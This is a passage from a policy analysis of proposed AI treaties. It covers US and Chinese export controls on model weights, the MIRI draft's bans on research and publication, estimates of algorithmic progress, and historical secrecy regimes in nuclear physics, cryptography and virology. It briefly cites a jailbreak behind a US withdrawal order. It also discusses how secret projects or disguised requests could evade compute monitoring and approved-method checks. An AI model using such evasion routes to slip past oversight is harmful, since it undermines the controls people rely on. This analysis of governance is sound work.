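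If Moonshot had kept K3's weights private until today, it would have to register before uploading them. If it waited until the final catalogue took effect, it would also need a license, which it would probably get quickly. It could offer K3 through its own website without registering or getting a license. But if Moonshot had trained K3 on core data, the draft would ban exporting the model, presumably including an open release.

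Moonshot has since published the full weights of a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. On November 21, People's Daily reported the release as recent and called the model the world's largest open-source model, which would put it at 2.8 trillion parameters or more. The registration duty would apply if the release came after October 16. K3's earlier release would not exempt K3.1 Pro, which has new weights. The article does not mention a registration. Whether or not Moonshot registered, the announcement did not stop foreign users from getting the weights.

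### The American rule of January 2025

The United States wrote a control on model weights nearly two years before China did. In January 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the AI Diffusion rule, which mainly concerned chips. The rule put close allies in the top tier, limited computing power for most of the world, and shut out the countries in the bottom tier, including China. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the rule also aimed to prevent cyber theft of model weights.

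The rule created a new export category, 4E091, for the weights of certain closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP. A Chinese translation of the rule, CCID's *人工智能扩散框架* (2025), confirms that the control covered only closed weights. CSIS places GPT-4, Gemini 1 Ultra and Claude 3 Opus at around 10²⁵ FLOP, so the rule applied to future models trained with about ten times as much compute.

A foreign developer that trained a model on American chips could also need permission from the US government to sell the model's weights, according to Caixin Global (2025). Advanced open models were exempt because American officials judged that their economic and social benefits outweighed the threat.

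The rule also exempted closed models that were less powerful than the best open-weight model, on the reasoning that a license protects little if anyone can download something better. Which models needed a license therefore depended on what other developers published. If a Chinese company released an open-weight model stronger than some American closed models, those American models would no longer need a license, even if they were still dangerous.

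The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, shortly before its main requirements were due to take effect. The control on weights was therefore never tested, and it is not known, for example, how the government would have decided which of two models was more powerful.

### The June 2026 withdrawal order

The next American action concerned hosted models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the Commerce Department told the company that it needed a license to export Fable 5 and a second model, Mythos 5, to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Khawam (2026) reports in the Lawfare article *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic disabled both models for all customers worldwide because it could not verify each user's nationality in real time. The models returned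 on July 1.

The department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that a particular export needs a license and requires no public rule or comment period. According to *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026), the government apparently acted because of a jailbreak (a way of getting around a model's safeguards) and a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Chris McGuire, an analyst on the podcast, complained that Canadians had lost access to the models while loopholes still allowed China to get the chips used to make them.

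The order was crude, since the government had asked for a restriction on foreigners and Americans lost access too. It also treated a foreigner's use of a hosted model as an export, although the weights never leave the owner's servers. Khawam links to a Harvard Law Review blog post on whether such use is an export. China's draft, by contrast, excludes hosted access.

But the order did take two of the world's most capable models out of use within days, and the government later allowed them to return. A similar letter from either government to Moonshot about K3 could have made the company delete its own copy and close its website, but it would not have affected the copies already downloaded.

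### After the weights are public

American export rules generally do not apply to published technology, and free-speech law might limit attempts to require a license for publishing weights. Khawam nevertheless argues that export controls can reduce the risks of open-weight models if governments apply them at the right chokepoints, where a government can still stop or slow something.

Hardware is probably the most important chokepoint for the largest models. At 16-bit precision, K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 5.6 trillion bytes. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 billion bytes of memory, so holding the model would take 70 chips. Compressing the weights to four bits each would reduce this to 18, still more than the 16 that the MIRI draft would allow outside monitored facilities. Some people could run the model on fewer chips by keeping most of it in slower memory, but they would wait much longer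 for each answer. Most users will therefore rely on cloud companies, which governments can identify and regulate. Regulating these companies would not restrict smaller models that fit on a laptop.

Governments can also put pressure on the developer. In July, the Trump administration was reportedly considering adding Chinese AI companies to the Entity List, which would require American suppliers to get a license before exporting to them. Govrin also reports a second option, cybersecurity advisories that would discourage American businesses from using Chinese models. David Sacks, an AI adviser to the administration, objected that this is "how you lose the AI race". Either measure might reduce a company's income or its ability to train the next model, but would not affect a criminal group that already had the weights.

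Restricting distillation is another way to act before the next open release. Govrin notes that Anthropic accused Moonshot in February 2026 of using 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to train its Kimi models. If a Chinese developer needs an American hosted model to improve its own, the American company can try to block the developer's accounts, and the government could require the company to verify its large customers' identities. Such a requirement would be a much narrower use of export law than the June order, though developers can hide behind resellers and false identities.

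### What a treaty could borrow

Officials in both countries have used 10²⁶ FLOP as a threshold in a control on models, so it would be easy to propose. It may be too high, since DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1 405B both fall below it, and algorithmic progress would weaken it further each year. China's tests of model size and ranking partly make up for this, and a treaty could combine the threshold with both tests.

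The United States and China have both favored open release. The American rule exempted open weights, and the Chinese draft would license them almost automatically. In July 2026, both countries were among the 21 Asia-Pacific economies that signed the Chengdu Statement, which, according to Govrin, endorses open-source AI development with "strong security assurance". A ban on releasing powerful weights would therefore reverse both governments' stated policy.

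The United States and China disagree more about hosted access. The United States has treated it as an export in at least one case, while China wants its companies to keep selling it freely. This difference could help in a negotiation. If an agreement restricted open release but protected hosted access, Chinese companies could keep serving foreign customers, and governments could still withdraw a dangerous model. American officials would have to accept limits on orders like the one in June, and other countries would want some assurance that neither government could cut them off without warning.

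Requiring notice before release is probably the easiest element to adopt. Developers in either country could notify both governments a fixed number of days before publishing the weights of any model that met one of the three tests. China already requires registration and would mainly need to share the information. The United States has no equivalent for open-weight models, since its voluntary review apparently excludes them, but it could extend that review to cover them.

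China's registration form would need changes for this purpose. Exporters must state on it who will receive the technology and what the deal is worth, which matters little when anyone can download the weights. An agreement to prevent catastrophic misuse would need to require the developer's test results, including tests of versions without safeguards, and a waiting period long enough to review them. It would also have to cover releases inside a country. Export law covers transfers to foreigners, so a Chinese company that gave its weights only to Chinese users would not have to register the release, even though one of those users could put the weights online the same day.

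## Limits on publishing AI algorithms

Of the four main drafts, only the book's treaty and the MIRI draft would restrict AI research. Both would ban conducting or publishing the most sensitive research.

### What the research ban covers

Article VIII of the MIRI draft restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI" or make compliance harder to verify. It lists four kinds:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its capabilities or dramatically reduce the computing needed to develop it
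- ways to train models across scattered computers outside monitored facilities, or to evade the compute thresholds
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Research on specific applications stays unrestricted if it does not advance general AI abilities. Examples include medical diagnostics, drug discovery, climate modeling and robots built for particular tasks.

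Restricted research would be either Controlled or Banned. Governments would monitor Controlled research and open it to an international review body, the Research Controls division. They would have to prevent Banned research. The draft does not say which methods belong in which class.

A party could not conduct, fund, host, supervise, teach or publish Banned research. Scher and colleagues made this list long so that nobody could escape the ban by dividing a project between countries, for example by hiring a person in one country to operate chips in another. Controlled research could apparently still be published. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with a research ban, including having inspectors review Controlled research before publication.

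The book's version, Article VIII of *If Anyone Builds It*, is broader. It restricts any improvement to frontier methods that makes AI more capable or makes its "development, deployment, or use" more efficient. It also restricts research into every kind of AI other than machine learning. A technique that only made an existing chatbot cheaper to run would be restricted. The MIRI article seems to allow such a technique, although its commentary says the ban needs to cover algorithms for running models as well as training them.

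Every party would have a representative in the Research Controls division, which would interpret the categories, answer researchers' questions and adjust the categories' boundaries as AI changed. The 30-day emergency procedure for compute thresholds would also apply to research restrictions. But if the United States or China refused to renew an emergency restriction, researchers could publish the method the next day, and no later vote could make it secret again.

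### The list of approved methods

The MIRI draft also tries to control the use of new methods by having the technical body list approved techniques for training runs above 10²² FLOP. If inspectors found an unfamiliar training algorithm in a developer's code, they could refuse the run and would have evidence that someone had done restricted research.

Scher explains that this might catch a secret project that develops a new method on a few hidden chips, since the project would probably want a much larger cluster to take full advantage of the method. Almost all large clusters would be monitored, so the project would have to show inspectors its code or do without the extra computing. A project with enough hidden chips to both develop the method and use it at scale would escape the check, as would anyone training below 10²² FLOP. The book's treaty requires developers to submit their code but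 has no approved list.

The list could also slow work that the draft is meant to protect. A medical researcher would be free to invent a new training method for a diagnostic model, but could not use it in a run above 10²² FLOP until the technical body approved it.

Better training data would be harder to police than new algorithms. Scher notes that inspectors may struggle even to define a prohibited improvement in data, and that techniques for proving which data went into a model are not ready for use. This would leave a large gap in the restrictions if better data accounts for most recent AI progress, which is plausible according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

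### The drafters' three reasons

Scher and colleagues give three reasons for adding research limits to a cap on computing. The first is steady algorithmic progress, for which they rely on Ho and colleagues' estimate of a threefold gain each year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the estimate is based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, over which time the computing needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months. This is a factor of 2.7 a year, which people usually round to three. The 95 percent confidence interval for the halving time is 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to a yearly factor of about 6.3 down to 1.8.

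The second reason is that progress can come in jumps, such as the transformer's factor of 7.2. Scher and colleagues worry especially about methods that get more out of fine-tuning or the computing a model uses while it answers.

Their third reason is that someone may find an approach that needs far less computing power than deep learning, the training of large neural networks that current AI relies on. The candidates they mention include brain-inspired AI and older rule-based methods. They think much more efficient algorithms are likely to exist, since people learn from much less data than today's models do.

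Scher and colleagues argue that a government that left research alone and instead kept lowering the thresholds would eventually have to monitor consumer computers. They think this may not be possible and consider it morally undesirable in any case. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window*, also from MIRI, that governments would probably need some research limits to restrain AI for more than a few months.

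### Newer estimates of algorithmic progress

The threefold estimate only covers the period up to 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length. Later estimates span a much wider range. Barnett's is 3 to 60 times a year.

The top of that range comes from MIRI's own *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which looks at models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. For each level of capability, it tracks the least computing any model had used to reach that level and measures how quickly that amount fell. The median across levels is a 16-fold drop per year, and a weighted average is 60-fold. The post's forecast for the following year was about 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200.

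*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used a similar method and got a median of about 10 times a year, with individual results from 2 to 400. It warns that the data are sparse and the method unreliable. Epoch AI's best guess is also 10 times a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50.

Other recent estimates are closer to the old figure. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a factor of about 6 a year for modern models, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses a range of 2 to 6 from a 2024 study. In 2025, Amodei guessed about 4, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. An estimate based on the falling price of using open-weight models, adjusted for cheaper hardware, comes to 3.2.

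Each of these numbers is highly uncertain. Developers often keep their training compute secret and can tune models to do well on the benchmarks researchers use to compare them. Some methods also assume that every company has equally good software at any given time. Epoch AI reports a criticism that this assumption could have made one of its earlier estimates up to nine times too fast.

The highest estimates also measure progress in catching up with existing models, which is easier than moving ahead of them. A developer can catch up through distillation. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 percent of the original's capabilities and needed only 3 percent of its training compute. If the compute needed to catch up falls 60-fold each year, existing abilities will soon take very little compute to reproduce, which matters a great deal for diffusion. But it doesn't follow that a small training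 run will soon produce a model far beyond today's best.

Another complication is that some methods help large training runs more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer with the LSTM, an older design for language models. According to Epoch AI, the paper found that the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. The paper estimates that the switch from the LSTM to the transformer accounts for 72 percent of the efficiency gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale, at the training sizes of 2023.

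If this is right, much of the measured progress came from using a few good ideas in ever larger training runs, and a cap on training would slow that progress even without a research ban. This weakens the drafters' argument from steady progress but makes sudden advances look more important. However, the experiments were small, and the estimate extrapolates from them across several orders of magnitude.

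### What four years would do to the thresholds

If algorithmic progress makes training three times more efficient each year, training will be 3⁴, or 81, times more efficient after four years. A legal training run at the 10²⁴ FLOP cap could then produce a model as capable as one that takes 8.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train today, about twice the compute Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

The limit on unmonitored chips would become less effective at the same rate. To keep the most powerful unmonitored cluster as weak as it was at the start, governments would have to lower the limit from 16 H100s to about 0.2 of one H100 (16 ÷ 81), roughly the power of a high-end gaming graphics card.

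Now suppose the research restrictions halve the logarithmic rate of progress. Four years would then bring as much progress as two years did before, a factor of 3², or 9. The chip limit would fall to about 1.8 H100s, which is still very low but might be enforceable.

The table repeats the calculation for two of the newer estimates.

| Progress per year without restrictions | Value of a 10²⁴ FLOP run after four years | Chip limit needed | Value if restrictions halve the rate | Chip limit needed |
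|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 8.1 × 10²⁵ | 0.2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.8 |
| 10× | 10²⁸ | 0.002 | 10²⁶ | 0.16 |
| 20× | 1.6 × 10²⁹ | 0.0001 | 4 × 10²⁶ | 0.04 |

If algorithms improved tenfold a year, restrictions that halved the rate of progress would not be enough, because the thresholds would still erode faster than they would at the old rate with no restrictions.

The drafters hope for a much larger reduction. Scher guesses that criminal penalties, social stigma and the loss of investment would cut total effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. If a tenth of the effort remained and progress slowed in proportion, a tenfold yearly improvement would drop to about 1.26-fold, and after four years a run would be worth only 2.5 times as much. Progress would probably fall by less than effort does, because the remaining researchers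 would try the most promising ideas first.

The calculation is pessimistic in assuming that every improvement works as well in small runs as in large ones and reaches everyone who might break the rules. Methods that only help at large scale would be much less useful to someone with a few hidden chips.

### How much depends on publication

Leading AI companies already keep many of their methods private, so a ban on publishing would change little about how they work. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) tries to separate progress shared by all developers from the advantages of particular companies. Shared improvements made training 7.5 times as efficient over the period the paper covers. Developers differed by a factor of up to 61 in the compute they needed to reach the same capability.

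Secret methods don't explain all of that variation, since models from the same company also differ considerably. Shared progress can also spread through departing employees and leaks as well as papers. But the comparison suggests that published methods are only part of what makes a developer efficient. At the frontier, computing grew by a factor of nearly 5,000, which mattered far more than shared or secret methods.

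Technical progress had its largest effects below the frontier, where it made existing abilities cheaper, so a publication ban would do most to slow developers who are trying to catch up. This is the intended result for an agreement about diffusion, but a publication ban meant to prevent ASI would leave out the companies most likely to build it first. That is why the drafters also want to ban the research itself.

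Keeping algorithms secret slows a hidden project only temporarily. Scher expects that if companies stopped publishing and leaking their methods, outsiders would have to rely on what the open-source community knows, which is perhaps several months behind the frontier. He adds that algorithmic secrets are hard to protect because they are often small pieces of knowledge.

Publication matters more for training across scattered computers because, as Barnett points out, both leading companies and smaller groups still publish research on it. Better methods could let someone combine many small clusters, each of them legal, into one large illegal training run. This is probably the strongest case for a narrow publication limit, since the research directly threatens the monitoring system and much of it is still published openly.

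A ban on doing research is harder to enforce than a ban on publishing it. Scher cites a 2025 study by Barnett, which found that researchers had developed about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing capacity than eight H100s provide, or around 10²¹ FLOP in total. This is below both the 16-chip limit and the level at which a developer must report a training run. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster this small.

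The drafters argue that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers need more chips to find out which are worth using. They also think most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could begin with publication and funding, which are much easier to see than private experiments.

### Separating safety from capability research

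The plan in the MIRI draft depends on safety research succeeding. One of its possible conditions for lifting the restrictions is a strong field of alignment research with a record of success over several years. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and it studies the same general-purpose models that the draft would stop developers from improving.

Article VIII exempts research on specific applications but has no equivalent exemption for safety research. The technical body could authorize otherwise prohibited training runs for safety evaluations. A new alignment method would be unrestricted only if it did not materially advance AI toward ASI, which the Research Controls division would have to judge.

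Such judgments are hard to make in advance. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 and tested it mainly on machine translation. An official reading their paper then might well have classed it as research on a specific application, yet the transformer is the drafters' main example of a dangerous leap. Safety research can also advance AI capabilities. Training models on human ratings of their answers began largely as alignment research, and it also made chatbots much more useful and easier to sell. Testers checking for a dangerous ability look for ways to get the best possible performance from a model, and other people can use those techniques to make the model more capable.

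The draft restricts methods that would "significantly" increase capabilities or "dramatically" reduce the computing needed, but it gives no numbers. Negotiators could set a threshold, for example by restricting any method that cuts the computing needed for a given test score by more than half. Officials would then have a clearer rule, but nobody would know whether a method crossed the threshold until someone had run the experiment and so already done the research.

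The Controlled category would partly solve this problem by letting alignment researchers continue under monitoring and share sensitive results only with cleared colleagues. This would preserve some of the work, but the work would be slower and newcomers would find it harder to join.

Scher and colleagues accept that the restrictions may have to be "somewhat broad within AI", and hope they will do negligible damage outside it. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher also acknowledged that benign AI activities are hard to tell from dangerous ones. In his later work on verification, he warns that well-meaning officials could harm permitted research by applying the rules badly. The distinction is workable for a program that reads X-rays or for a better general method of training chatbots. Much of alignment research falls between these two cases, and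 the draft leaves the decision to officials whose posts do not yet exist.

### The loss of outside scrutiny

When a company publishes its methods, outsiders can look for mistakes, repeat experiments and dispute its claims about safety. A ban on publishing would remove some of this scrutiny, although companies that keep their methods secret have already reduced it.

Limits on publishing algorithms would also make the agreement harder to evaluate. Epoch AI attributes the uncertainty in estimates of algorithmic progress mainly to a shortage of good public data. If developers published less, independent researchers would have even more trouble judging whether a threshold was too high or too low. The technical body could test models, but under the MIRI draft it would publish detailed findings only if its director thought this might be necessary to reduce the risk of human extinction.

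Secrecy would also give officials considerable power over researchers. Someone who thought the Research Controls division had banned a harmless method might be unable to describe it publicly to argue against the ban. Scher lists political repression and the suppression of legitimate research among the possible abuses of a verification system.

Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. They suggest limiting abuse through narrow legal powers, shared international control and transparency. An agreement could go further and require developers to publish safety test results while keeping training methods confidential, but neither the book's treaty nor the MIRI draft does this.

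### AI systems that do research

The drafters designed their research ban for human researchers, who are few and take years to train. If AI systems could do the same work, anyone with the weights and enough chips could run many copies of them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warned that algorithmic research might be automated relatively early. Automation would speed up progress and force inspectors to monitor ever smaller amounts of computing.

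In their notes on the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to contribute much to creating superintelligence. That assumption is already out of date as a basis for a treaty. By June 2026, Scher expected that when an agreement took effect, AI systems would be doing a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it.

Scher thinks inspectors would have one advantage because intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. Software could scan what models are working on and flag forbidden research, or chips could block any model that was not on an approved list. Both methods would work only on monitored chips, and users might disguise their requests. Scher also suggests making new models bad at AI research, for instance by limiting computer code to 5 percent of their training data,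 which would make them much less useful as programming assistants.

Automated researchers would still need computing power for their experiments. If the benefits of the best new methods appear only in large training runs, a compute cap would slow automated researchers as well as human ones. Nobody outside the leading companies knows how severe this bottleneck is. Better data and other improvements that work at small scale might let automated research continue without large experiments.

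Barnett concludes that governments should prevent anyone from training a model that can automate AI research, since controlling it afterwards would be much harder. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a single cluster of a few chips can run it. If a developer released the weights of such a model before an agreement took effect, the MIRI draft would leave them in circulation, and a small group could use them to continue the banned research.

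## How earlier bans on publishing dangerous research fared

Governments and scientists have tried to keep dangerous research in nuclear physics, cryptography and virology from spreading. Nuclear secrecy lasted longest, partly because anyone who learned the secrets still needed uranium or plutonium to build a bomb. American controls on encryption software lasted through the 1990s, but the software spread anyway. Official advice to redact two bird flu papers lasted about three months.

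### Nuclear research

In early 1939, physicists learned that a uranium nucleus can split and release neutrons, which might split other nuclei in a chain reaction. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist working in the United States, wanted to keep further results from Nazi Germany. That spring, leading American and British physicists agreed to stop publishing, according to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project. Frédéric Joliot, the leading nuclear physicist in France, refused, apparently because an American journal had printed a letter submitted before all the Americans had joined the agreement. Most physicists then went on publishing for about another year.

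In April 1940, the physicist Gregory Breit proposed a committee to control publication in American journals. Editors began sending it sensitive papers and following its advice on whether to delay them. The system had no legal force, but Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes the physicists' censorship as fairly complete by the time it was established, more than a year after the first attempt.

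The most valuable secret was probably a measurement showing that carbon absorbs few neutrons, which meant graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. If the Americans had published their result, the Germans might have found the mistake. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) quotes Arvin Quist's history of the episode.

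However, outsiders could see that research was missing from the journals. TIME reported during the war that the Physical Review had gone from two issues a month to one because secrecy left so little new research to publish. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that fission papers had disappeared from American journals and wrote to Stalin to urge work on a bomb.

Some of the withheld papers stayed unpublished for about five years. Physicists in California submitted their first reports on plutonium in early 1941, and the Physical Review printed them in 1946. APS News (2024) reproduces letters from March 1946 between the journal's editor, John Tate, and the physicist Edward Condon. Condon agreed that more delay would only harm research, but he wanted to check with every possible authority first because of the "spy scare hysteria".

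Congress replaced this voluntary system with law in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The act created a category called restricted data, which covered information on making and using atomic weapons, producing nuclear material, and using that material to generate energy. Such information is "born secret," meaning that it is classified from the moment someone creates it, even if that person works at a university or private company and has never seen a government document. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let officials share nuclear research with industry to promote nuclear power. It also made declassification easier by changing the test from whether release would harm national security at all to whether it posed an "undue risk."

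Much of the secret work on the atomic bomb got out anyway. The government published Smyth's account in August 1945. Early the next year, a group of physicists submitted a book on nuclear fission to the publisher McGraw-Hill, insisting that any physicist could work out its contents from Smyth's report and recent journals, as Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* recounts. Spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, gave details of the bomb's design to the Soviet Union, which tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, but no terrorist group is known to have built one.

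The main court test of the restricted data rule came in 1979, when The Progressive, a Wisconsin magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said all the information came from unclassified sources. A federal judge, Robert Warren, blocked publication in March. Warren accepted that wrongly blocking the article would seriously infringe free speech, but thought that wrongly allowing it "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation", according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia.

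The order held for about six months. In September, a Wisconsin newspaper, the Press Connection, published a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. Morland's article appeared soon afterwards. According to *U.S. v. The Progressive*, neither it nor other articles of the time contained the technical detail needed to design a weapon. The design principle had stayed out of public view for 28 years, but by then the Soviet Union, Britain, China and France had all built hydrogen bombs.

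### Cryptography

In the early 1990s, American law classified strong encryption software as a munition. Exporting it required a license from the State Department, and officials treated posting the code on the internet as an export. They wanted American intelligence agencies to remain able to read foreign communications.

In 1991, the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated for about three years and brought no charges.

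The rules also treated paper and disks differently. In 1994, the State Department allowed the engineer Phil Karn to export a textbook, Bruce Schneier's *Applied Cryptography*, but not a floppy disk containing the book's source code. PGP's supporters took advantage of this difference. MIT Press published the program's source code as a book in 1995, and two years later volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of printed pages of a newer version and rebuilt the program from them.

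The controls were more effective for ordinary commercial products. American companies generally sold foreign customers web browsers with 40-bit keys, which have about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995, the French researcher Damien Doligez broke one in eight days using spare time on office and university computers. The domestic version used 128-bit keys, which would have taken 2⁸⁸ times as long to search. So the rules left many law-abiding foreigners with weak security, while people with something to hide could download PGP. In 2015, years after the rules were relaxed, researchers found that many websites still supported export-grade encryption and that attackers could trick browsers into using it.

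Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the licensing system in court. He had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish the code and a paper explaining it. A district court ruled in 1996 that source code is speech. In 1999, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed and ruled that the licensing rules restrained that speech unconstitutionally. The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the panel's decision so a larger panel could rehear the case.

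The government changed the rules before the rehearing, so the Bernstein case left no binding precedent. From January 2000, people could post publicly available encryption source code online without a license if they notified the government. American companies had complained for years that they were losing sales to foreign competitors, and the controls were not keeping the technology from anyone determined to get it.

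### Bird flu

The H5N1 bird flu virus has killed roughly half of the people known to have caught it, but it does not spread easily between people. In 2011, Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin separately made viruses derived from H5N1 that could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual laboratory stand-in for people in flu research. Fouchier submitted a paper to Science and Kawaoka one to Nature.

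In December 2011, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the general findings without the methods or the exact mutations. The board could not order this. Both journals were willing to consider redaction if the government found a way to give the full papers to scientists and health officials who needed them, including those in countries where the virus was circulating. In January 2012, flu researchers agreed to suspend this kind of experiment for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

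The government never found a workable way to share the details selectively. Many people had already seen the manuscripts, and Fouchier had described the work at a conference in Malta in September. In February, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favored full publication after a delay. The advisory board reviewed revised versions in March and voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. Both papers had appeared in full by late June.

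After this, the US government focused more on reviewing experiments before they began. A rule issued in March 2012 required federal agencies to review dangerous work on 15 pathogens and toxins when they funded it. Intervening at this stage avoids having to recall information that reviewers and colleagues have already read. This would be harder with AI because private companies fund most frontier research.

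### The policy of leaving research open

The White House set out general US policy on open research in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). The directive followed a National Academy of Sciences study of how American technology was reaching the Soviet Union. The study found that a great deal had leaked but that universities and open scientific communication had contributed little.

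Under NSDD-189, the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Fundamental research means basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish. If national security requires control, the government is supposed to classify the work, preferably making that decision before it awards the grant. The directive applies to federally funded research at colleges, universities and laboratories. It excludes proprietary research, so it offers little protection to an AI company's internal work on algorithms, even if the company later decides to publish it.

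The directive also permits restrictions under "applicable U.S. Statutes", such as the arms export law that officials used against Bernstein. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, welcomed the directive at the time but warned of a loophole. A president could also replace the directive. Universities still rely on it. Stanford's policy page *Fundamental Research* (2021, updated 2025), for example, uses the directive's definition to separate open research from work subject to export rules.

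American policy still tries to combine openness and security. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), published in August, warns against unduly slowing innovation when protecting sensitive science. It supports "cooperative mutual restraint" in some areas, citing the bans on biological and chemical weapons, but rules out halting technological progress. According to Nextgov's *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* (2026), the strategy calls for automated security checks on research proposals and continuous monitoring of federally supported projects.

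The main international exemption for public-domain information comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 countries, including the United States and Russia, coordinate export controls on weapons and on technology with both civilian and military uses. China is not a member, but its own draft catalogue has a similar exemption. Global Affairs Canada's guide to Canadian export controls includes the standard exemption, which covers technology that is already public, basic scientific research, and the information needed to apply for a patent. The European Union's *EU list of dual use items (Annex 1)* (2025) exempts public-domain information and basic research even from its controls on nuclear technology.

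Governments disagree about when the exemption begins. Under US export rules, sending a manuscript to a foreign journal counts as publishing it. But the Dutch government argued that the results in Fouchier's bird flu paper were not yet public and that the work was too practical to be basic research, so he needed an export license to send the paper to Science. Fouchier applied under protest and received one. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds.

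A treaty that banned publishing AI algorithms would have to override these exemptions. Wassenaar would not legally prevent this, because it is a political commitment and each member writes its own law. But its members decide by consensus, so any member, including Russia, could veto a change to the shared exemption. Countries joining an AI treaty would probably do better to leave the export rules alone and pass a separate ban on publication, as the United States did with restricted data.

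### Free speech in the United States

A ban on releasing weights and publishing research would face its hardest legal test in the United States, where the First Amendment protects speech. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect training algorithms, which people write, read and discuss, but probably not weights. They compare weights to object code (the machine-readable form of a program), which the Ninth Circuit did not protect in its Bernstein ruling.

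Rozenshtein (2024) takes a similar view of weights in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. An opposing view, published in Lawfare, is that language models are models of expression and have a clear claim to be treated as speech themselves. The Supreme Court has not ruled on weights or ordinary software.

Even if code is speech, governments can regulate what it does. In 2001, a federal appeals court upheld an order against distributing a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs, although it accepted that code can be expressive. Mark and Scher also cite a 2008 case in which a court refused to dismiss charges against an engineer over the export of nuclear reactor simulation software. A limit on releasing dangerous weights could therefore survive a legal challenge even if courts treated the weights as speech.

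A ban on publishing research would be much harder to defend. Courts presume that a prior restraint, an order that stops speech in advance, is unconstitutional. In 1971, the government tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and lost. Two of the Supreme Court justices in the majority wrote that the government would have to show "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. It would have to meet a similar standard to stop someone from publishing a training method, and Mark and Scher doubt that speculative risks from AI would be enough. The MIRI draft's bans on publishing and teaching research would be especially vulnerable to legal challenge. Its cap on training looks safer because it regulates the operation of computers.

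A licensing system for weights has better prospects. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) accepts that the First Amendment status of weights is unclear, but still recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. This seems sensible, since courts may take years to settle the question. Mark and Scher list the protections that courts have required when a license restricts speech: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to judicial review, and a burden on the government to justify refusal. A treaty body that could block a release for unpublished reasons, with no appeal to a court, would lack most of these protections.

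Congress would also have to act. According to Mark and Scher, no agency has the authority to restrict open weights or classify AI research in general, and recent Supreme Court decisions require a clear grant of power for such important rules. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, also finds that the Court has left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight AI. Even after a new agency drafted a rule, the ordinary process could take another eight months: 90 days of White House review, 60 days of public comment and another 90 days of review. Congress could shorten this by exempting the agency from some of the steps.

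### What a treaty cannot change

A treaty would not remove the First Amendment problem. The leading case, Reid v. Covert (1957), concerned two women whom the military had tried for killing their husbands, American servicemen stationed abroad. Agreements with Britain and Japan allowed military trials, but the Supreme Court held that the women, as civilians, were entitled to a jury. Justice Hugo Black wrote in the lead opinion that no agreement with a foreign nation can free the government from the Constitution's limits.

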